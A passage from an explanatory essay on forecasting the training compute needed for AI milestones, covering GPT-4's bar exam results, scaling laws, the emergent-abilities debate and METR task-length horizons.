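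Martínez's estimate of the 15th percentile for written work is probably a few points too low, because he excluded everyone with a written score below 135, and some of those people pass by doing well on the multiple-choice questions. Katz and colleagues reject his lower overall ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

For a compute scale, the percentile matters less than whether the model passed, because passing is the milestone. But a forecaster would be wrong to describe GPT-4 as better than 90% of lawyers. Even on a generous reading of the evidence, it scored about as well as the average new lawyer on the exam overall and below that average on the written answers.

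### How little compute a pass needs

GPT-4's training compute is an upper bound on what the exam required in 2023, and the scores of smaller models help narrow the range. Katz and colleagues tested several earlier OpenAI models. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained two small Meta models specifically for the multiple-choice questions. They collected 1,514 practice questions from online study materials, used up to 225 per subject, and trained each version on a single graphics processor.

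| Model | Average score | Best reported setting | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained on bar questions | 37% | 49% | 8 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 34% | – | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on bar questions | 53% | 67% | 7 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 50% | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 80% | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The compute figures for the Llama models assume six operations per parameter per token, with 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 and about 15 trillion for Llama 3. They exclude the extra training on bar questions, which used very little compute by comparison. The GPT-3.5 figure assumes the model used a tenth of GPT-4's compute, a common estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed.

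OpenAI's models give the clearest bounds on the training compute needed, because they include a failure and a success that are unusually close together on this scale. GPT-3.5, trained with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, failed the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, and GPT-4, trained with ten times as much, passed it. A general model trained with OpenAI's methods of the time therefore probably needed an amount between those figures.

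Fernandes and colleagues conclude that neither of their models passes, because they use the average human score of 67.5% as the standard. But Llama 3 8B passes by the rough 60% standard in its best setting, and it scored 62% in one setting even before it was given any of their practice questions. If that counts as passing, the multiple-choice half needed only about a thirtieth of GPT-4's compute by 2024.

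There are good reasons not to count this result. Llama 3's average was only 53%, and the 67% is the best score from many settings, all tried on the same 200 questions. Chance alone moves a score on 200 questions by about three percentage points in either direction, so the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. Some of the practice material also came from a larger model, Llama 3 70B, which Fernandes and colleagues used to rewrite the explanations in a standard legal format. The small model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the larger one.

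Neither small model was tested on the essays or performance tests, which make up half the exam. None of these studies shows a model smaller than GPT-4 passing the whole exam, so the best-documented upper bound on the training compute required is still about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The requirement may be much lower, since developers rarely look for the minimum.

Results from later models have added little for forecasters. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, got 15 of 20 sample questions right. That is almost exactly GPT-4's percentage, but with only 20 questions the score could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

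### Why a pass means less for a model than for a person

A licensing exam can be short because human abilities tend to go together. A law graduate who can apply the rules of evidence to an invented case can usually also follow a conversation with a client, notice that a document is missing and remember last week's instructions. A language model may have the tested ability without the others, so the same score is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

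GPT-4's performance was uneven even within the bar exam. Compared with people who passed, it ranked at the 69th percentile on multiple choice but near the bottom in writing. Its results on other written tests were also modest. OpenAI reported that it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature, an exam for high-school students, and at about the 54th on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, where it ranked no higher than GPT-3.5. Martínez considers essays closer to lawyers' daily work than multiple choice is.

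Test questions may also resemble the model's training data. OpenAI reported that it had checked its training data and not found the exam questions, but Fernandes and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can verify this. A search for the exact questions would also miss similar ones. The web has many practice questions with explanations, as Fernandes and colleagues' collection shows, and the training data of a model trained on much of the web probably includes many of them. Human candidates also study practice questions, but they remember far less and take the exam without notes, while Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it open-book.

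Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The performance tests supply the relevant law and tell candidates not to rely on cases they think they recognise. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with these tests, yet gave it 4.2 points out of 6, the same as for the essays. If their grading was sound, some of GPT-4's legal reasoning carried over to unfamiliar material.

The exam also leaves out much of a lawyer's work. It tests general law rather than the law of any particular state. Its longest task takes 90 minutes and comes with all the necessary documents, whereas a lawyer may have to gather the documents and then find out what the client wants. Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 could still invent sources and misread facts, and recommended that a person check its work.

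A more recent test comes closer to one routine legal task, checking whether a cited source supports the point it is cited for. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large models, includes 308 pairs, each made up of a passage from a judicial opinion and a passage it cites. The model has to decide whether the cited passage directly supports the first one, indirectly supports it or contradicts it. The answer key comes from the words that introduce the citation, such as "see" for support and "contra" for contradiction. GPT-4 scored 0.41 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance over the three categories, while guessing would score about 0.3.

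The model that passed the bar exam was therefore only slightly better than chance at this task. Judges may not use the introductory words consistently, so even a careful lawyer might fall well short of a perfect score. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and newer models may do much better. Still, the result shows that passing the exam did not guarantee a skill that law firms expect of their most junior staff, so the two milestones would need separate positions on a compute scale.

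### Converting exam scores into powers of ten

Exams might also show how quickly models move through the range of human performance as compute grows, rather than marking a single point on the scale. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to use them this way in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay he describes as more speculative than his usual work.

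He converted percentiles into standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a normal distribution, someone one standard deviation above the median is at the 84th percentile, and someone two above is at the 98th. The conversion is needed because the same gap in percentiles can represent different gaps in score. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th takes the same gain in score as moving from the 84th to the 98th, although it means passing more than twice as many people.

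Greenblatt then compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on several exams. GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and 0.5 higher on the SAT, the college admission test. On the GRE the gain was 1.0 for quantitative questions and 1.4 for verbal ones, and on AP calculus it was 1.9. He estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more. He concluded that each order of magnitude of effective compute improves scores by around one standard deviation, "with big error bars".

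The exams he used give gains that differ by a factor of almost four. He left out the bar exam, which gives a larger gain than any of them. Martínez's estimates imply a standard deviation of about 35 points among first-time candidates, so the 84-point gain from ChatGPT to GPT-4 is 2.4 standard deviations.

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (standard deviations) | Gain per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
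| SAT | 0.5 | 0.3–0.5 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 | 0.7–1.0 |
| LSAT | 1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 | 0.9–1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 2.4 | 1.6–2.4 |

The average depends heavily on which exams go into it. Including GRE writing, for example, would add a row of zeros, because GPT-4 made no progress on it. The standard deviations aren't equivalent either, because each is the spread of scores within a different, self-selected group. People who take the LSAT want to become lawyers, and people who take AP calculus are good at mathematics. The bar exam percentiles showed how much the choice of comparison group can matter. GPT-4's GRE verbal score was also close to the maximum, so that test may understate the gain.

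Greenblatt also found support in OpenAI's reasoning models. o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the last on competitive programming and on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt guessed that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar. But he was counting compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This support is weaker than it looks, because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute does not necessarily mean a tenfold increase in total training compute.

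Greenblatt's other comparisons gave higher rates. From the progress of AlphaGo Zero during one training run, he estimated 2 to 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. The link between brain size and IQ suggested 2 to 6. The upper figure is based on one standard deviation of brain size being a difference of about 12%, so a brain ten times larger would be 20 standard deviations above average. Each of those corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ, for a total of 6. No human brain is remotely that large, and people with bigger brains may differ in other ways that help them think. Greenblatt gave the brain-size estimate little weight.

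Applying the conversion to jobs raises another problem, because GPT-4 could not do the median lawyer's job even though its exam score was close to the median. It scored at the 45th percentile of new lawyers who had passed the exam. At one standard deviation per order of magnitude, four more orders of magnitude would make it the best lawyer in about 30,000, but that calculation starts from a level GPT-4 had reached only on the exam. Greenblatt avoids this problem by assuming that AI has already matched top researchers and asking how far further progress would carry it beyond them. He still needs the rate measured on exams to apply to research.

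A related argument holds that the range of human IQ spans only about two orders of magnitude of effective compute. AI models typically go from failing a benchmark to nearly mastering it over about one order of magnitude. On IQ tests, a person's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If those two transitions are equivalent, one order of magnitude corresponds to about 50 IQ points, and the 90 points between three standard deviations below average and three above correspond to a little under two orders of magnitude.

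That works out to 3.3 standard deviations per order of magnitude, about three times Greenblatt's estimate. The equivalence is doubtful because the length of the transition partly depends on benchmark designers, who mix easy and hard questions to stop models from mastering a benchmark too soon. Even supporters of the argument accept that the true figure could be anywhere from 25 to 100 points. The two orders of magnitude also cannot describe differences in the brain's raw computing power, because human brains vary far too little in size and energy use.

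Direct measurements give a lower rate. TrackingAI, a project that tests models on IQ-style questions kept offline, recorded a rise in scores from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or about 15 points a year. If effective compute grew by an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the gain is one standard deviation per order of magnitude. The human range would then span six orders of magnitude instead of two and take six years to cross.

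## Controlled scaling experiments: what more compute predictably improves

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than compute, so comparing their exam scores can't show how much of the gain came from scale. Researchers can remove the other differences by training a family of models at several sizes with the same design, text and training procedure. They then fit a curve to the smaller models' results, extend it to a larger model and check the forecast against that model's actual result. The curve is a scaling law, and the family of models is often called a scaling ladder.

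To place a milestone on a compute scale this way, a forecaster has to predict two things. The first is how much the model's loss, its error in predicting text, will fall with more compute. The second is what a model with that loss will be able to do. Predictions of loss have been much more accurate than predictions of ability.

### From compute to loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

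Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, where A sets its size and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and B and β work the same way.

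The constants they published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of dots in a published chart, and the formula fitted them poorly. The fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers later confirmed, and rounding had made matters worse. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The refitted formula is

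L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the large model Chinchilla, found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.16 times as much of each.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
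| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

The loss falls by 0.053, or 2.7%. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower it by only 0.035, because each increase removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss. The larger model typically gives the correct token a probability of 14.6%, compared with 13.9% for Chinchilla and 16.2% for a perfect model. These figures don't show which tasks the larger model could do that Chinchilla couldn't.

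DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test the advice to scale parameters and training text in equal proportion. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, although Chinchilla did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ noticeably in ability.

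The loss curve can hold well beyond the runs used to fit it. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, built Delphi, a series of increasingly large runs, and registered a forecast of the loss for the largest, which used 10²³ FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The refitted Chinchilla curve is so flat that a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to an error of roughly 15% in compute, and a 2% error in loss to a factor of five in compute.

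That flatness makes it hard to estimate how much compute a given loss requires. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four real sets of training runs and searched for curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest run. Within each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. These are extremes, and some of the spread arises because the standard fits could have been better. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

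The two versions of the Chinchilla formula, both based on the same experiments, differ in the same way. With parameters and data increased equally, the original constants give a loss of 1.81 at about 80 times Chinchilla's compute. The refitted formula never gives a loss that low, because its floor is 1.8172.

### From loss to ability

The relation between loss and performance on particular tasks is much less regular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models grow, some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse, even while overall loss falls smoothly. One reason is that loss is averaged over all tokens, which hides changes in the few that matter for a given task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost identical losses can differ substantially in ability, and that only a minority of scaling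 laws for task performance extrapolate reliably.

The best-known difficulty is that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores stay close to random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above that level. According to *Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues listed 137 examples, and a chart of eight of them shows a rapid rise at about 10²² FLOP. That is between the training compute of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower the threshold, and they did not claim that each ability needs a fixed amount of compute.

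*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. A model that adds two long numbers and gets one digit wrong scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. When the three researchers gave partial credit, scores rose gradually with model size because larger models got more of the digits right.

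A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p²⁰. Suppose also, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
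|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 78% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would score about 0 and 1. A researcher who had only those two scores would see almost no progress, although accuracy per step had risen from 60% to 80%. With 1,000 times more compute, the model would go from failing almost every task to completing more than half of them.

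Small gains in per-step accuracy can produce a large jump in success on the full task. The jump still matters because an employer usually needs the whole task done, so an all-or-nothing score is often the right one for a milestone. Partial credit helps a forecaster predict the jump only if the forecast of per-step accuracy is very precise. For a task with 20 independent steps, if a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per step and the model reaches 97%, its success rate on the full task is 54% instead of 36%.

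### Replies to the scoring argument

Several researchers have found jumps that remain after a change of scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct answer, and the squared error of its probabilities. The last two measures can change gradually, but on all three, performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. They suggest defining an emergent ability by that level of loss instead of by a model's size. A forecaster would still have to see a model cross the threshold before knowing where it was.

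*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where progress stays uneven under different measures, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also questions how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo decided which results counted as emergent. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their emergence score would be 8.5, the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. That is below the cut-off the three researchers used, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

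Chance also affects performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models learned addition from different random starting points, their results on longer numbers fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. If larger abilities behave the same way, a given amount of compute may give only some probability of reaching a milestone, and a single training run is weak evidence of how much compute the milestone requires.

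*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes another objection, by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the instructions). On that view, test scores may rise suddenly without the model gaining a separate new skill.

The dispute has narrowed since 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps, because researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. A forecaster can therefore use partial credit to look for early progress, but can't assume that ability is improving smoothly whenever a score stays flat.

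### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

OpenAI gave an early demonstration in 2023, when it reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extending a curve from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the success rate. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth.

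Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, ran a larger test. They trained 130 models and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks directly from compute, without forecasting the loss first. Their formula has only two constants for each benchmark:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

Here C is training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the score so that random guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

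These results are good, but the extrapolation covers less than one order of magnitude. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded scores within five points of random guessing because they were too noisy. That is sensible for fitting a curve, but it means the method works only once a model has begun to succeed at the test.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, examined how quickly such forecasts get worse as they extend further beyond the compute of the models used to make them. They used Pythia, a family of eight models, and tests in which the model has to write out an answer instead of choosing one. They forecast the performance of the largest Pythia model, trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, by fitting curves only to models trained with less compute. They then repeated this with different limits on the largest model included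 in the fit.

On GSM8K, the forecasts became useful once the largest fitted run was within about two orders of magnitude of the target. The error then settled at around 10% of the logarithm of the success rate. For a model that solves 10% of the problems, that means a forecast between 8% and 13%. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants were unreliable. The study covers a single model family, and the two-orders-of-magnitude threshold might differ for another recipe or test.

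Extrapolating much further is risky. The fitted curve for a single attempt at each GSM8K problem includes a permanent error term of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the success rate above 14%. Yet the largest Delphi model scored 25.9% with less than five times the compute of the largest Pythia model. The two evaluations were not identical, but a ceiling fitted to one training recipe may not apply to another.

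Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried predicting success from the probability a model assigns to a correct worked solution. Forecasts for the largest model were no more accurate overall, but the relationship was stable across about five orders of magnitude, which seems more promising for long-range forecasts. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability.

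### Using hints to see progress earlier

The newest method deals with small models that score almost nothing on a test. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues made the test easier by degrees. They showed a model the first part of a correct solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each word. With enough help, even weak models got some answers right. The researchers then fitted one curve relating scores to both compute and the amount of help, and used it to predict the score with no help.

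On GSM8K, Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% without help. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP put the score of the 10²³ FLOP model 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP still left the forecast 12 points too low. The version of the hinted method that uses a stronger model forecast the score to within 3 points using only runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandfold extrapolation in compute.

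Using hints improved the forecast even more for one family of finished models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on AIME mathematics problems. A standard curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the largest would score almost 100%, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

These tests used past results, because all the large models already existed. The Delphi forecasts needed several training runs at most sizes. With only the original runs, their average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also requires problems with verified solutions that a researcher can reveal a little at a time. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such problems to become harder to write as models improve.

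### How far the forecasts reach

Hoffmann and colleagues were cautious about their longer projections. They calculated that the best model size for about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 10 trillion parameters, but they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. They also saw signs that the best model size was not following a straight line on their logarithmic chart. Later tests have extended the range. In the longest, van Adrichem and colleagues made a forecast, with help from a stronger model, from runs that used 5,600 times less compute than the target (about 3.7 orders of magnitude).

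| Forecast | What it predicted | Orders of magnitude beyond the fitted runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | up to 0.8 | about 2 points off on average |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | GSM8K success rate | about 2 | about 10% off, on a logarithmic measure |
| Marin | Loss of the largest Delphi model | 2.5 | 0.2% off |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score, with hints from a stronger model | up to 3.7 | 3.3 points off on average, 6.6 at most |

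These distances are long enough to help a developer plan its next model. An increase in compute as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is within the tested range, provided that the training recipe stays the same and the test has a clear score.

Replacing knowledge work may be much further away. Even extrapolating 3.7 orders of magnitude from Grok 4 would reach only about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Repeating the step from AlexNet to GPT-4 would put that milestone over 300 times higher than that. The next jump Aschenbrenner projects is smaller, but about half of it comes from better algorithms, which a controlled experiment keeps fixed.

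Even if the milestone turned out to be close enough, a forecaster would have no agreed test for it, and so no scores to plot for the small models and no way to check a forecast for the large one. Using loss to bound the compute for human-level work avoids the need for a test, but someone still has to decide what loss would be low enough.

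## Comparisons across models: scores and task length against compute

Controlled experiments study one family of models at a time, and those models are usually much smaller than the systems people pay to use. Researchers can instead take models that many developers have already released, look up how much compute each one used, and see how ability rises with compute across the group. They plot some measure of ability against the logarithm of training compute and fit a straight line:

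ability = a + s × log₁₀(training compute)

The slope s is the gain associated with ten times more compute, and a sets the height of the line. This method takes little work and covers many orders of magnitude. But the models also differ in age, data and design, so s also includes gains from anything else that improved alongside compute.

### Test scores against compute

In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) of Epoch AI compared models' scores on two tests with the compute used to train them. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a set of competition mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP scored no better than chance, and some scored worse because they handled the question format incorrectly. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about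 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the rise was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend.

Neither line can continue indefinitely. Guessing on GPQA gives a score of 25%, and a line that starts there at 10²⁴ FLOP and rises 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute would reach 100% at about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Scores usually flatten as they approach 100%, however, and even a perfect score on GPQA would not show that a system could do a job.

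Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain why scores follow an S-shaped curve. They apply the reasoning of the 20-step example, in which one mistake ruins the whole task, to an answer of T tokens. If the avoidable part of the loss falls with compute C as A/C^α, then

accuracy = e^(−T × A/C^α)

Under this formula, accuracy is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Near the top, the error rate is approximately T × A/C^α, so its logarithm falls in a straight line without limit. With the exponent from the Chinchilla experiments, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, and going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would take 6.5 orders of magnitude more. Released models have improved much faster than that, so the formula explains the shape of the curve better than the rate of improvement.

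The same progress can therefore look nearly finished on one measure and endless on another. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so once accuracy is near 100%, he or she gains little from a larger model. The other wants to leave the AI alone for as long as possible and benefits from every increase in scale. Employers who differ in the same way would disagree about how much compute it takes to replace a knowledge worker.

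### Joining many tests into one scale

A single test can't cover the whole range of models, because weak ones all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, both measured in the same units, and assumed that

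score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The curve's steepness, which varies by test, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models and tests link them. Epoch AI uses this method, with newer data and different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

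On the original scale, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09, Grok 4 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues estimated capability without using data on training compute. When they later plotted capability against the logarithm of compute, the points fell roughly along a straight line. The method did not force this result, so it is good evidence for measuring progress in orders of magnitude of compute.

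The slope is less certain. Across all models with known compute, capability rises by 0.51 units for each tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues also measured the slope within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and found an average of 0.39, with individual generations ranging from 0.28 to 0.46. (They use natural logarithms, and these figures are converted to base 10.)

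GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above GPT-4, a gain that would take 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute at the average Llama slope. Ho and colleagues say GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute. That puts GPT-5 at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, only 0.7 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4. At the Llama slope, the extra compute accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

### Task length as a measure of ability

A capability score of 2.65 means little to most people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One very short task asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest takes eight hours and involves making a program for testing trading strategies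 run much faster. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, and ran each model about eight times on each task. For each model they then fitted

chance of success = σ(β × (log horizon − log task length))

The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon among the models available at the time doubled about every seven months. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

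Later models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours, and a model's horizon is hard to estimate when it fails few tasks.

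METR has since tried to raise this ceiling. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as much longer tasks whose human completion times are estimates.

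Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone to forecast. New employees often become useful after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background as a person does. A one-month horizon is therefore a rough stand-in for the ability of a knowledge worker, though it is about ten times longer than the 16 hours METR could measure reliably in May.

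### How much compute a one-month horizon might need

An informal online analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, matched METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of both and found a slope of 0.694. Ten times more compute therefore went with tasks 10^0.694, or about five, times longer. To go from a one-hour horizon to a 167-hour one, a model would need

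log₁₀(167) ÷ 0.694 = 2.22 ÷ 0.694 = 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute

The fit was only moderate, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. A second line, through only four GPT models, fitted better and had a slope of 0.509. At that slope, the same step takes 4.4 orders of magnitude more compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, to remove most of the differences in method. They found a slope of 0.454. They measured Llama's horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from other test scores.

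Ho and colleagues provide another check. They found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's horizons well and that one extra unit of capability multiplies task length by about 40. Combining that conversion with the average Llama slope gives 0.62.

| Basis of the slope | Growth in task length per tenfold compute | Orders of magnitude from 1 hour to 167 hours | Compute for 167 hours, starting from GPT-4 (FLOP) |
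|---|---|---|---|
| All models with known compute | 4.9× | 3.2 | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| Capability scores within three Llama generations | 4.2× | 3.6 | 6.4 × 10³⁰ |
| Four GPT models | 3.2× | 4.4 | 1.0 × 10³² |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | 2.8× | 4.9 | 6.4 × 10³² |

The last column starts from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its horizon of about four minutes. The results differ by a factor of almost 400. The informal analysis estimates that 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could supply 10³¹ FLOP in a year at 90% utilisation. At a more typical 30% to 50%, they would supply 3 to 6 × 10³⁰, which would be enough for a one-month horizon on the first row's slope but far too little on the slopes in the last two rows. The highest result in the column is close to the 9.4 × 10³² obtained by repeating the step from AlexNet to GPT-4, but probably by chance, because using other image classifiers in place of AlexNet gave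 anything from 10²⁹ to 10³⁸.

The two slopes from within model families differ mainly because of Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose more slowly with compute in that generation than in the earlier two, and they don't know why. Their Llama 3.1 figure alone implies that tasks get 2.8 times longer with each tenfold increase in compute, the same as Whitfill and colleagues found. Meta trained every size of the model on the same text, so the larger versions gained parameters but no data, which is an inefficient use of compute. Whitfill and colleagues' line fitted better after they corrected for this, but the slope still showed signs of falling at the largest sizes. If it keeps falling, a one-month horizon needs more compute than any row of the table shows.

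### When compute and date rise together

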